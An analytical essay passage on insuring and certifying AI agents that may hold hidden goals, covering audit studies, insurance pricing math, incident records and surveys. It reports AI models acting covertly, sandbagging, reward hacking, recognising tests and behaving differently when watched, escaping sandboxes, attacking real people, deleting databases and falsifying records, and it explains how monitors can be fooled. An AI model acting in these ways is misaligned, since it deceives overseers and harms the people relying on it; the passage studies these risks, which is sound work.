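Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists three conditions that make scheming possible: the model's goals differ from its developer's, it pursues them consistently across many contexts, and it knows enough about its own situation to act on that knowledge. A model that meets all three would do well on benchmarks and performance evaluations, because a good score helps it reach a setting where it can pursue its goals.

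Red teaming has a better chance of finding a hidden goal. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first often gives in by the tenth message. But this mostly shows how the agent responds to pressure, and an agent may act on a hidden goal without any pressure. Chaos testing could reveal such a goal by accident. For example, testers might switch off the agent's activity log to see whether the system recovers, and find that the agent starts granting refunds it had refused before. That would be more serious than a failure to recover, because it would suggest that the agent behaves differently when its actions aren't recorded.

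### A blind audit with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a well-known experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

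The three successful teams could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The fourth had only black-box access, meaning it could send the model text and read its replies. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence. It found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

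A certifier usually has less access to the model than the fourth team had. The tester can reach the model only through the vendor's instructions and filters, and AIUC-1's outside tests are run on the finished agent. The certifier does see some things the research teams did not, such as the agent's permissions, its tools and the vendor's procedures. The certifier can use these to judge how much damage a hidden goal could do, but not whether the agent has one.

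| Access | What it lets an auditor do | Who can normally grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished agent | Hold test conversations and observe actions | Vendor or deployer |
| Model through an API | Give it new instructions and collect many replies | Model provider, to any customer |
| Full written reasoning | Look for deception and mentions of tests | Model provider |
| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal workings | Model provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
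| Training data | Look for the source of a goal | Whoever trained the model |

A vendor that rents its model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can itself grant only the first kind of access, plus the data from any further training it did. An insurer that offers a discount for deeper access, as Trout and colleagues suggest, may therefore be asking for something the vendor does not have.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

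Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because investigators who have learned the answer cannot investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, and built 56 models for it to examine:

1. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and chose 14 behaviors to hide in it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.
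2. For each behavior, they trained some models on sample conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.
3. They trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method also penalized answers that revealed the behavior.
4. The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

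The researchers gave the investigator one additional tool at a time and repeated the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, in many variations | 53.2% |
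| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best three tools do not require access to the model's weights, but they require more freedom than a customer-service chat allows. Tools that looked inside the model were less useful than the audit by Marks and colleagues might suggest. For models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confession, these tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger method, they made the investigator slightly less successful. The attempt to make models more honest also led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

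How a model had acquired its behavior affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behavior from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing it. On that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group would most resemble a model that developed a goal by accident.

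One of the 14 behaviors closely matches the refund agent's. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely exposed this, and tools for examining the model's internals did not help. But when the investigator made the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this clue, the investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might lead a refund agent to write a customer's message containing its trigger phrase. The test would be cheap to run if the provider allowed it.

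Detection rates in real audits could be lower or higher than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behavior planted through narrow training may be easier to find than behavior that develops more gradually. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, and a certifier who listed ten possible faults for every agent would alarm many vendors whose agents had none of them. On the other hand, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

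### What an audit could save on the premium

In the earlier pricing example, a 1% annual chance that the refund agent gives away $1.6 million added $28,800 to the premium. Suppose an audit finds 58% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If the agent passes, about 42% of the risk remains, so the extra charge falls to roughly $12,100 and the retailer saves about $16,700 a year. At the 22.2% detection rate from the hardest models, the audit would save only about $6,400.

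Neither amount would pay for much expert work. But if 10,000 retailers use agents built on the same model, one audit of that model could save them a combined $64 million to $167 million a year. Examining a widely used model once, in depth, therefore makes more sense than examining thousands of agents superficially. Vendors that train the model further would still need to have their own versions checked.

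The calculation depends on two numbers that no insurer has: the chance, before any testing, that an agent has a hidden goal, and the rate at which tests detect goals that nobody planted. Experiments like AuditBench can improve the estimate of the detection rate, but not of the initial chance.

### When models recognize a test

Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to measure how often models act covertly. They defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for a task. They never told a model to do this, but created situations in which it would help the model achieve a goal. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases and its o4-mini in 8.7%.

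The researchers then trained both models to consult a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini. An underwriter who took these figures at face value would lower their estimate of losses from covert actions by about 97%.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the two measurements used different methods, and says one possible reason for the difference is that the models recognized the tests. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%.

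The researchers edited o3's written reasoning to find out whether this recognition changed its behavior. The model acted covertly more often when they removed the idea that it was being tested, and less often when they inserted it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a company deploys the model.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving out this kind of safety training. During an experimental OpenAI training run meant only to improve capabilities, mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In July 2026 Apollo Research also reported that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their products makes models seek reward more, which means doing whatever they believe their grader favors. A certifier is also a grader, so a model with this tendency could pass a certification test and still behave differently with customers.

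In the 2025 study, the researchers also planted a goal by training o4-mini to sabotage a successor called "GPT-5". The model then acted covertly more often, even in situations unrelated to sabotage. This is encouraging for auditors, because a goal with side effects is easier to notice. The training against deception largely suppressed the goal, but further red teaming found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist correction, so this was a fairly easy version of the problem.

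In September 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways. Apollo added that the models often guessed wrong about the purpose of a test. Companies now use much more capable models.

### The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which behaved better than some of its predecessors in several tests. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that it was less likely to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. According to Help Net Security, when the sandbox was deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

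Mythos 5.2 also recognized tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviewed each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

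An underwriter would want to know whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, and by how much. cheema criticizes Anthropic's report on the model for giving little or no estimate of either. Anthropic could produce an estimate by repeating the tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, much as the OpenAI and Apollo researchers did when they edited o3's reasoning.

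The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without it affecting any choice, and because the two organizations used different tests.

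XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that two evaluators found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed on whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. A retailer would benefit fully from better training, but might not benefit at all if the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

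Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An underwriter therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed percentage to every measured failure rate, because some failures might be rarer in real use.

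Anthropic's overall risk rating is of limited use for pricing insurance. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its report on Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk remains low for the newer model (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But a model could deserve that rating and still cost an insurer $1.6 million in refunds, a loss far too small to count as catastrophic in this sense.

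Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a distinction more useful to an insurer. It considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere and has gone unnoticed "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the refund agent's, it argues that the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

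### Why 3,000 clean tests no longer bound the error rate

An underwriter who sees no errors in 3,000 test conversations reasons in three steps:

1. The agent made no errors in 3,000 independent tests.
2. By the rule of three, its error rate in tests is probably no higher than about 0.1%.
3. The tests resemble real use, so its error rate with customers is probably no higher than 0.1% either.

The first two steps remain valid when the agent recognizes tests, but the third does not, because the agent may act differently in a conversation that looks like a test than in one that looks real, even if the customer asks for the same thing. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate in the second step more precise but would not make the third step valid.

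A simple model shows how much information is lost. Let *r* be the share of tests that the agent recognizes. Suppose it makes no errors when it recognizes a test, errs at rate *p* when it does not, and never mistakes a real customer for a tester. Its error rate in tests is then

(1 − r) × p,

and after *n* tests without an error, the rule of three gives

p < 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)).

Only tests that the agent does not recognize as tests provide evidence about *p*. The premiums below use the earlier formula, which gave $180,000 for an error rate of 0.1%.

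| Share of tests recognized | Informative tests out of 3,000 | Upper bound on the error rate in use | Premium at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | $180,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | $360,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | $1.8 million |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% | $4.5 million |
| 99.9% | 3 | No useful bound | None |

The 96% row uses AISI's figure for illustration, but a routine question about a refund probably contains fewer clues that it is a test than an alignment evaluation does. The retailer could make its tests harder to recognize by replaying real customers' conversations with the payment system disconnected, though the agent might still notice that the payments never arrived.

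The underwriter also does not know *r*. Counting how often the agent writes that it may be in a test gives only a minimum for *r*, because the agent can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic avoids this limitation by examining the model's internal workings, which an outside underwriter normally cannot do.

Even if *r* were zero, the bound would not cover conversations that contain a trigger phrase. An auditor who solved evaluation awareness would therefore still have to find the trigger.

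### When an insurer can ignore the motive

An insurer could reply that it can set a premium by knowing how often losses happen and what they cost, without knowing why they happen. Suppose the refund agent has a hidden goal of pleasing customers, which leads it to grant a wrong refund in 0.5% of conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations would reveal about 15 errors, and the retailer would find about 5,000 a year in its records. The insurer would charge five times as much as for an agent with a 0.1% error rate, and that price would be right whether the errors came from a hidden goal or from bad arithmetic.

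Monitoring strengthens the argument. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies. Companies commonly have a second AI agent review the first one's actions and written reasoning. Simpler software, like Harbor's, enforces fixed rules regardless of the agent's reasons. If a hidden goal caused regular losses, they would soon show up in the accounts and become an ordinary cost.

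Permissions limit the rest. The earlier limit of 500 refunds a day caps the retailer's loss at $40,000 a day, but it reduces only the speed of the loss. If nobody notices for 40 days, the agent can still give away $1.6 million. The maximum loss is

daily limit × days until someone notices,

so an insurer should ask about the second number as carefully as about the first.

This argument is mostly right for a customer-service agent with narrow permissions and independent checks on every payment. The retailer would gain more from a better refund check than from research into the agent's motives. The argument is weaker when harm is rare, delayed or concealed.

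If a hidden goal has a 10% chance of causing a large loss in any given year, the insurer's records will look excellent in most years. Claims from thousands of policyholders would normally reveal such a risk sooner, but not if they all use the same model and the same event would trigger the goal for all of them.

A coding agent could also leave a weakness in a company's software that nobody exploits for two years. By then, the insurer would have renewed the policy twice at a price based on a record with no claims, and would probably have offered the same price to other companies that use the agent.

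Harm that an agent conceals may never lead to an insurance claim. Suppose a purchasing agent buys $20 million of supplies a year and quietly favors one supplier, which raises the company's costs by 1%, or $200,000 a year. Every purchase is within the agent's authority and every invoice is correct, so neither a monitor that looks for forbidden actions nor a count of errors would reveal the favoritism. The insurer can ignore the agent's motive because nobody will file a claim.

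An agent that falsifies records, as Replit's did, can also defeat a monitor that relies on those records. Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a similar weakness if the reasoning leaves out what matters. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It added that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

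The motive also matters when a company decides what to do after a loss. If the retailer thinks its agent miscounted the days since a purchase, it will correct the date calculation and put the agent back to work. But if the agent was pursuing a hidden goal, it may cause another loss in a way the correction doesn't prevent. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a stock trader who breaks the law but covers their tracks well enough to look as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more successful.

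### Deeper audits and who could require them

Unlike a certifier, an auditor with access to a model's weights and training data could search the data for examples that might have taught the model a hidden goal, such as thousands of conversations in which an unusual phrase leads to a refund. If a vendor has trained the model further, the auditor could also compare its internal workings before and after that training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent that made this comparison was significantly better at identifying what the extra training was about than one that only asked questions. The comparison would suit cases in which the vendor's own training produced the hidden goal.

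The auditor could also repeat tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. The OpenAI study came close to this because OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to its models' hidden reasoning during the project. In July 2026 Apollo argued that outsiders should also evaluate models during training. They could then see when a behavior first appeared, perhaps before the model had learned to conceal it.

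*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at level 4 they verify a company's claims continuously and in a way that would withstand an attempt to deceive them. Audits would cover the whole organization as well as its models, and auditors would have secure access to unpublished company information. The paper also discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, an arrangement that critics of AIUC-1 consider a conflict of interest.

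A higher level would help an insurer decide how far to trust a provider's account of its training and tests. It would not necessarily reveal a hidden goal, because an honest provider might not know about it. Auditors would still depend on methods like those in AuditBench, which missed many planted behaviors even with access to the weights.

Current outside reviews vary widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's August report for the research organization METR. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced more access for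 independent evaluators.

Providers can also skip a review. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without the institute's testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute did test Mythos 5.2 two months later, but an insurer relying on its results would have had none for Mythos 5.1.

No insurer is known to require access to a model's weights or training data before it covers an agent. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to reward deeper access, acknowledge that such access creates security risks and extra work. Four people affiliated with AVERI co-wrote the paper, so linking insurance to deeper audits has support from both fields.

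An insurer that wanted to require such an audit would have to persuade the model provider, which is usually not its customer, to allow it. A single insurer of small retailers has little influence over Anthropic or OpenAI. A group of large insurers could refuse to cover agents built on any model without a recent independent audit, and a mutual owned by the providers could require one from each member. Under either arrangement, the provider could let auditors examine the weights on its premises rather than give them a copy.

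## What incidents, claims and surveys show

An insurer that cannot get a deep audit of a model can still study past incidents involving agents. Public reports describe many of them, but rarely give the cost and almost never establish why the model acted as it did.

### Documented losses

| Case | Reported cost | Who bore it | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | $650.88 in damages | Air Canada | Error |
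| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Arup | Criminals used deepfakes |
| Wolf River Electric, 2024 | At least $110 million claimed | Wolf River, unless Google pays | Error |
| Replit's coding agent, 2025 | No figure reported | Presumably the agent's user | Agent acted against instructions |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No figure reported | Presumably PocketOS | Agent broke its rules |
| Swedish TV show, October 2026 | "Hundreds of days" of work | Presumably the producers | Unclear |

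The two largest sums in the table have little to do with agents. In one case, criminals used AI to impersonate executives of the engineering firm Arup on video calls and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer the money, so the loss did not result from an AI failure. In the other, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI Overviews, a search feature that writes summaries but takes no actions.

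Wolf River's sales staff noticed canceled contracts late in 2024. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River filed its own suit in March 2025 and, as Rosanes reports, is seeking at least $110 million. This demand is well above the tens of millions in lost contracts that Trout and colleagues describe.

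A Munich court has already ruled against Google in a similar case, over AI Overviews that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and made it pay 80% of the legal costs, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. Model providers put similar warnings in their contracts, but a company defamed by an AI system usually has no contract with the provider.

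The losses caused by agents are mostly deleted data. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' community site, that the PocketOS agent was doing a routine task when it found a key in the company's code and used it to reach the live database. The agent was Cursor's and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, but Cursor is a separate vendor. Mallett (2026) wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The mistake would matter in a claim because the two companies' contracts may promise different things.

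The Swedish case may have cost more. An agent reportedly deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*, and the broadcaster had to postpone the premiere, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server. If 300 days of editing cost $600 a day, redoing the work would cost $180,000, not counting any loss from the delay. An insurer would want to know why the agent deleted the files, who gave it access to the server, and whether the producers kept a separate copy.

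These accidents often happen quickly. In September 2026, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). That is too fast for anyone to step in, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand, such as a copy of the files that the agent has no permission to alter.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells products to prevent such damage, and an insurer can't work out what the cases cost from their number alone. Still, the count suggests that an insurer who considered only hackers would miss a good part of the risk.

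Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to Wolf River's contracts and several lawsuits over deaths, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions. They may be right, but record losses tend to rise with use even when each incident is no more dangerous than before. For example, if losses of twice the size are always half as common, quadrupling the number of incidents will typically make the largest loss about four times as large.

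### Lawsuits and incidents per use

US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, according to Trout and colleagues. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, which insures against such suits, that show growth of 137% over the same period.

The number of cases depends heavily on which ones are counted. For a separate analysis, Trout and colleagues used a litigation database at George Washington University, removed duplicates and kept only cases that involved generative AI or similar technology. This left 173 cases filed from 2023 to 2025, far fewer than the other count has for a single year. Neither total measures losses, since plaintiffs can drop a suit, lose it or settle for very little.

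That analysis, by AIUC, tries to build something like the figure for road deaths per mile driven. One index tracks incidents and another tracks use, and both start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press and volunteers
- OpenAI's reports on content moderation and child abuse material
- Anthropic's reports on banned accounts and child abuse material
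- lawsuits

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on model access, which has double weight.

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year, which means they doubled, and use grew by roughly 350% a year, which means it multiplied by 4.5. Over two years that makes 2² = 4 and 4.5² ≈ 20, so incidents per use fell to about a fifth. With the exact index values,

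3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196,

a fall of just over 80%.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per use, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | 3.77 times | 19.26 times | 19.6% |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 5.94 times | 19.26 times | 30.9% |
| Without ChatGPT's weekly users | 3.77 times | 33.58 times | 11.2% |
| AI Incident Database against companies' spending | About 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
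| OpenAI's moderation against ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

Trout and colleagues also removed each possible pair of series in turn. Of the 45 variants in all, 44 showed a clear decline. In the exception, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 145.8 times its starting value, mainly because the companies' reports are missing most of the data for 2023.

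Only the last row of the table compares incidents and use at a single company, and it shows a fall of just 12.5%. It covers one year, and OpenAI may have found more violations because it looked harder. Still, an underwriter would find that row much less impressive than the headline.

Trout and colleagues call the data, which have only three annual points, too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. The incident index mixes real harm with misuse that a company blocked and accusations made in court, and most of it concerns consumers. A banned account usually reflects a person's actions rather than an agent's. The retailer's wrong refunds would appear in the index only if they reached the press or a court.

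Underreporting could produce much of the decline. If the true rate of incidents per use had not changed, incidents would have grown 19.26 times. The index would then show growth of 3.77 times only if the share of incidents that people reported had fallen by 80%, for example from 25% to 5%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the AI Incident Database, because new chatbot errors are no longer newsworthy. Companies also have good reason to keep their agents' failures private.

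Even if incidents per use have really fallen to about a fifth of their earlier rate, insurers' costs may not have fallen. The expected loss per use would be unchanged if the average incident now cost five times as much, and the index doesn't record costs.

### Claims paid under AI policies

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an insurer paying for an AI agent's failure under affirmative cover. In the closest case, Munich Re paid for several small losses on a customer's fraud-detection model during the Covid lockdowns, but the model classified card transactions and did not act on its own.

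Insurers have been announcing products. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026. On the same day, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published a report with four loss scenarios: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the report does not identify which part of an insurance program would pay in each case.

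The lack of publicly reported payouts is weak evidence either that agents are safe or that insurers refuse claims. Many of the policies are new, and Cowbell's does not start until January 2027. Small losses fall below the deductible. Insurers and policyholders usually settle in private, and payments under older policies are hard to trace.

Some losses have probably reached insurers. Rosanes reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said that their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI. This does not mean that one in five policyholders had. Suppose each professional deals with 50 companies, and each company has the same chance *p* of a loss. The share of professionals who know of no loss is then

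(1 − p)^50 = 0.8, so p ≈ 0.45%.

If each professional dealt with 50 companies, a loss rate of under half a percent would be enough to produce Gallagher's result. The rate would be even lower if they dealt with more companies. Losses "linked to AI" can also include fraud like the one at Arup.

### Surveys of buyers and underwriters

The most quoted figures on demand come from the Geneva Association (2025). In February 2025 it surveyed 600 people who make or influence their organization's insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% were interested in cover for risks from generative AI, and about two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

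The sample included only respondents whose organizations already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so it left out companies that had little use for such cover. Trout and colleagues nevertheless write that over 90% of "business leaders" expressed a need for this insurance.

Respondents answered the question "How much extra would you be willing to pay for Gen-AI-related coverage?" with ranges, such as 10–20% of their organization's current insurance costs. They did not have to choose between real policies with stated limits, deductibles and exclusions. The Geneva Association calls the result surprisingly high and advises caution in a footnote.

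A company can truthfully say in a survey that it would pay 10% more for insurance to cover AI agents, and still turn down every quote it receives. Suppose the retailer in the earlier example now spends $200,000 a year on all its insurance. An extra 10% would be $20,000, but the premium for its refund agent was $180,000.

Many respondents may also have misunderstood their existing cover. More than 60% of medium-sized and larger firms believed their current policies covered generative AI risks, yet over 70% of them would pay at least 10% more for such cover. Some may want broader protection, and others may not have read their policies, which often don't mention AI.

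The survey offers some evidence of adverse selection. Companies that used generative AI most, and those that had suffered severe failures, wanted insurance most. Frequent small failures did not necessarily raise demand. Insurers might therefore attract many applicants with a history of severe failures, although heavy users may want insurance because they have more to lose.

Underwriters seem fairly relaxed about AI risks, judging by the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). Across all scenarios, 45% of responses rated policyholders' risk management as adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. Another 37% rated it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% rated it inadequate.

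These percentages come from very few people, who had little information. The Lloyd's Market Association collected 144 responses across 65 possible scenarios in the second and third quarters of 2025. It analyzed only the four most popular scenarios, which received between six and 19 responses each. For the scenario in which an AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline, 12.5% of respondents, probably one person out of eight, called the precautions inadequate.

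Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. A third of respondents did not know whether companies tested their AI adequately for mistakes in professional advice, but 89% rated the management of that risk as adequate. The survey's definition of AI was also broad enough to include self-driving cars, so the survey is a poor guide to opinions about agents.

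Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 3,235 senior leaders at organizations it describes as "on the leading edge of AI" in August and September 2025. Only 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% said they planned to deploy agents within two years. The companies judged their own maturity, and Deloitte sells advice on how to improve it. Some of those without a mature model may not have had agents to govern.

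Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between the underwriters' confidence and Deloitte's 21% figure. The direction of the gap is plausible, but the two surveys used different questions about different technology, and their respondents were describing different companies. A better test would be to have underwriters rate particular policyholders and then have an auditor check those ratings.

### Whether cover or certificates change decisions

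Companies that sell insurance and certificates say that both help customers adopt AI. The best evidence that customers need them is a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. These leaders might want insurance, but they might equally want a better product or more time to test it.

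CSIS writes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove that they have the relevant insurance, but it gives no figures for AI. Its main example is oil shipping. Nearly all major ports require tankers to be insured, so Iran's oil exports plummeted in 2012 when the US and its allies cut them off from tanker insurance. The retailer, however, can deploy a refund agent without showing anyone an insurance policy.

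AIUC puts a number on what insurers could contribute, about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years. The calculation starts from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will add 5.4% to output, or $1.97 trillion a year by the end of the decade. The IMF gives the US a score of 0.77 for its readiness for AI. AIUC assumes that the score would be 0.71 if insurers did badly and 0.79 if they did well, and scales the gain in proportion:

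$1.97 trillion × (0.79 − 0.71) ÷ 0.77 ≈ $205 billion.

The two alternative scores are assumptions, and they determine the result. Nobody has measured how much insurance changes the score. If it changed the score by 0.01 instead of 0.08, the same formula would give about $26 billion.

There also appears to be no published measurement of whether having an AI certificate or policy won a customer or shortened a sale, or whether lacking one stopped a deployment. The announcements from Fieldguide, BlackLine and KPMG are some evidence of a certificate's value, because they show that vendors think one is worth the money and work it takes to get, but they don't show that buyers care about it.

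A vendor could test fairly cheaply whether certification shortens security reviews by recording how long each customer's review took in the six months before certification and the six months after. If the median fell from 60 days to 40, while reviews of similar uncertified vendors still took 60, the vendor could attribute some of the drop to certification. Comparing certified vendors with all others would be less informative, because a vendor that can afford certification probably also has a better sales team.

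A shorter review would not prove that the agent was safer, either. It might only mean that buyers had stopped asking their own questions.

### Why incident reports rarely reveal a hidden goal

Trout and colleagues call Replit's case an alignment failure, but that label covers both misunderstood instructions and scheming, so it doesn't show why the agent deleted the data. The cases Cyera counts involved no attacker, but that rules out only one explanation, so their causes are also unclear.

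An incident is evidence of a hidden goal only so far as it is more likely with such a goal than without one:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the incident with a hidden goal ÷ chance without one).

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a coding agent has a hidden goal. If a careless agent is just as likely to delete a database as one with a hidden goal, a deletion does not change the odds. If an agent with a hidden goal is five times as likely as a careless one to fabricate records, finding fabricated records raises the odds to 1 to 200. The factor of five is invented, and investigators have no measured value to use instead.

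Mallett reports that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database apologized afterwards. An agent's own account of a mistake is not much help in investigating it, however, because what the model writes may not match the actual cause.

Replaying the incident would be more informative. An investigator could return the same model to the moment before the deletion, run it several hundred times in an isolated copy of the system, and change one detail at a time. If the agent deleted the database in 1% of runs normally and in 40% when an irrelevant phrase appeared in a file, carelessness would be a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated Mythos 5's attacks in roughly this way. A small company that has just lost its data is more likely to spend its money on recovering the data than on replaying the incident.

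The public record also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. If investigators had examined all 188 of Cyera's cases and found no hidden goal, the rule of three would put the share of cases with one below about 1.6%. That limit would apply only to damage that somebody saw and reported, so it would not cover a purchasing agent that favored one supplier without anyone noticing.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Insurers could use these reports to make policyholders keep the records needed for a replay, but insurers would learn only about losses large enough to claim.

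## What earlier insurance and certification markets show

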